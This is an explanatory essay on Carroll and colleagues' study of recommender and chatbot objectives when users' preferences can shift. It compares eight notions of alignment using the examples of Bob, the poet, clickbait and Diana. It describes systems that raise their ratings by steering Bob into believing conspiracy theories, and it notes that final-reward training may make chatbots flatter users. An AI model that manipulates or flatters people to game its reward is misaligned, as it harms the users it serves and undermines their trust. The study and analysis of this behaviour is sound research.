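Designers sometimes hope to prevent manipulation by making a system short-sighted. With real-time ratings, this works in Bob's case if the system plans at most two steps ahead. Showing him conspiracy theories yields a total of −100 over one step and 0 over two, compared with 10 and 20 for not showing them. Over three steps the totals are 100 and 30, so a system that plans that far ahead shows him conspiracy theories.

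Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases where a person can switch permanently from one set of preferences to another. If the person's average rating per step after the switch can exceed the best average available without it, a system that maximizes real-time ratings and plans far enough ahead will cause the switch. Longer planning also makes more kinds of influence possible, since a system can't learn a ten-step manipulation if it plans only five steps ahead.

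But short-sightedness can also cause manipulation. Clickbait gets higher ratings than ordinary news at first, but it leaves users disillusioned, so they later rate everything lower. A system that optimizes only for the present step chooses clickbait every time, while one that plans further ahead accounts for the later drop in ratings and mostly avoids clickbait. YouTube experimented with longer horizons partly for this reason. A designer should therefore lengthen the horizon when the harm from influence eventually lowers ratings, as disillusionment does, and shorten it when the harm raises them, as Bob's new beliefs do.

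### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose preferences count. The table lists what the best policy does under each objective in the cases of the poet, the clickbait, and Bob, who starts in his natural state.

| Objective | Preferences that judge each step | Bob | The poet | News or clickbait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at that step | Makes him a believer | Leaves him alone | News until the last step |
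| Final reward | The person's at the end | Makes him a believer | Talks him into poetry | News |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Leaves him alone | Talks him into poetry | Clickbait |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | Leaves him alone | Talks him into poetry | Clickbait |
| Myopic reward | The person's at that step, ignoring the future | Leaves him alone | Talks him into poetry | Clickbait |
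| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at that step, but preferences must follow their natural course | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News |
| ParetoUD | All the sets the person could come to have | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News |

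Final reward is roughly what chatbot developers use when they ask people to compare finished answers. It gives a system the most freedom to influence people, because only their final opinion counts. Carroll and colleagues suggest this may help explain why chatbots flatter their users.

The paper's own proposal is ParetoUD, where UD stands for "unambiguously desirable". A policy qualifies only if every version of the person that could arise rates it at least as highly as doing nothing, so each version has a veto. Among the qualifying policies, the system must choose one that can't be improved for one version without becoming worse for another. Natural Bob vetoes every policy that shows him a conspiracy theory, so the system does nothing.

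The last two rows of the table look faultless, but only because doing nothing, or sticking to ordinary news, happens to be a good answer in all three cases. In a fourth example, Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch. A digital personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want, although once she is energized she is glad of the nudges and wants more. Both of the cautious objectives leave her on the couch. They would often do the same to a student who isn't yet interested in a subject or a patient who doesn't yet want to change a habit, where influence is the purpose of the system. (The student and the patient are inferences.)

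### A comparison of cases

Each of the eight objectives has a weakness in some example, but this is not an impossibility theorem. Carroll and colleagues call their examples "proofs of existence of failure cases" and say only that a straightforward solution may not exist. Kleinberg and colleagues' result covers every possible way of assigning scores, whereas the comparison of eight objectives doesn't rule out a ninth without such weaknesses. The comparison also relies on readers agreeing that certain outcomes are bad, which the fairness theorems don't require once the criteria are stated.

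One of their arguments does go beyond the eight. Diana's ratings are the same numbers as Bob's, with "tired" in place of "natural" and "energized" in place of "believing", and the actions have the same effects. So any objective that depends only on ratings and effects must treat the two cases alike. No such objective can satisfy someone who thinks the system should nudge Diana but leave Bob alone. That premise is a moral judgement, and someone who thinks the system should leave Diana alone too can reject it.

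The argument also suggests that a better objective would have to consider how a change comes about and whether the person would accept being changed in that way. Most people distinguish the two cases on these grounds, but the model includes neither. Carroll and colleagues mention the possibility of letting people rate changes in their preferences as well as the system's actions. Diana could then approve in advance of becoming someone who likes exercise, and Bob could refuse to become a believer. The system would still need a rule for cases where people disagree, after changing, with their earlier ratings.
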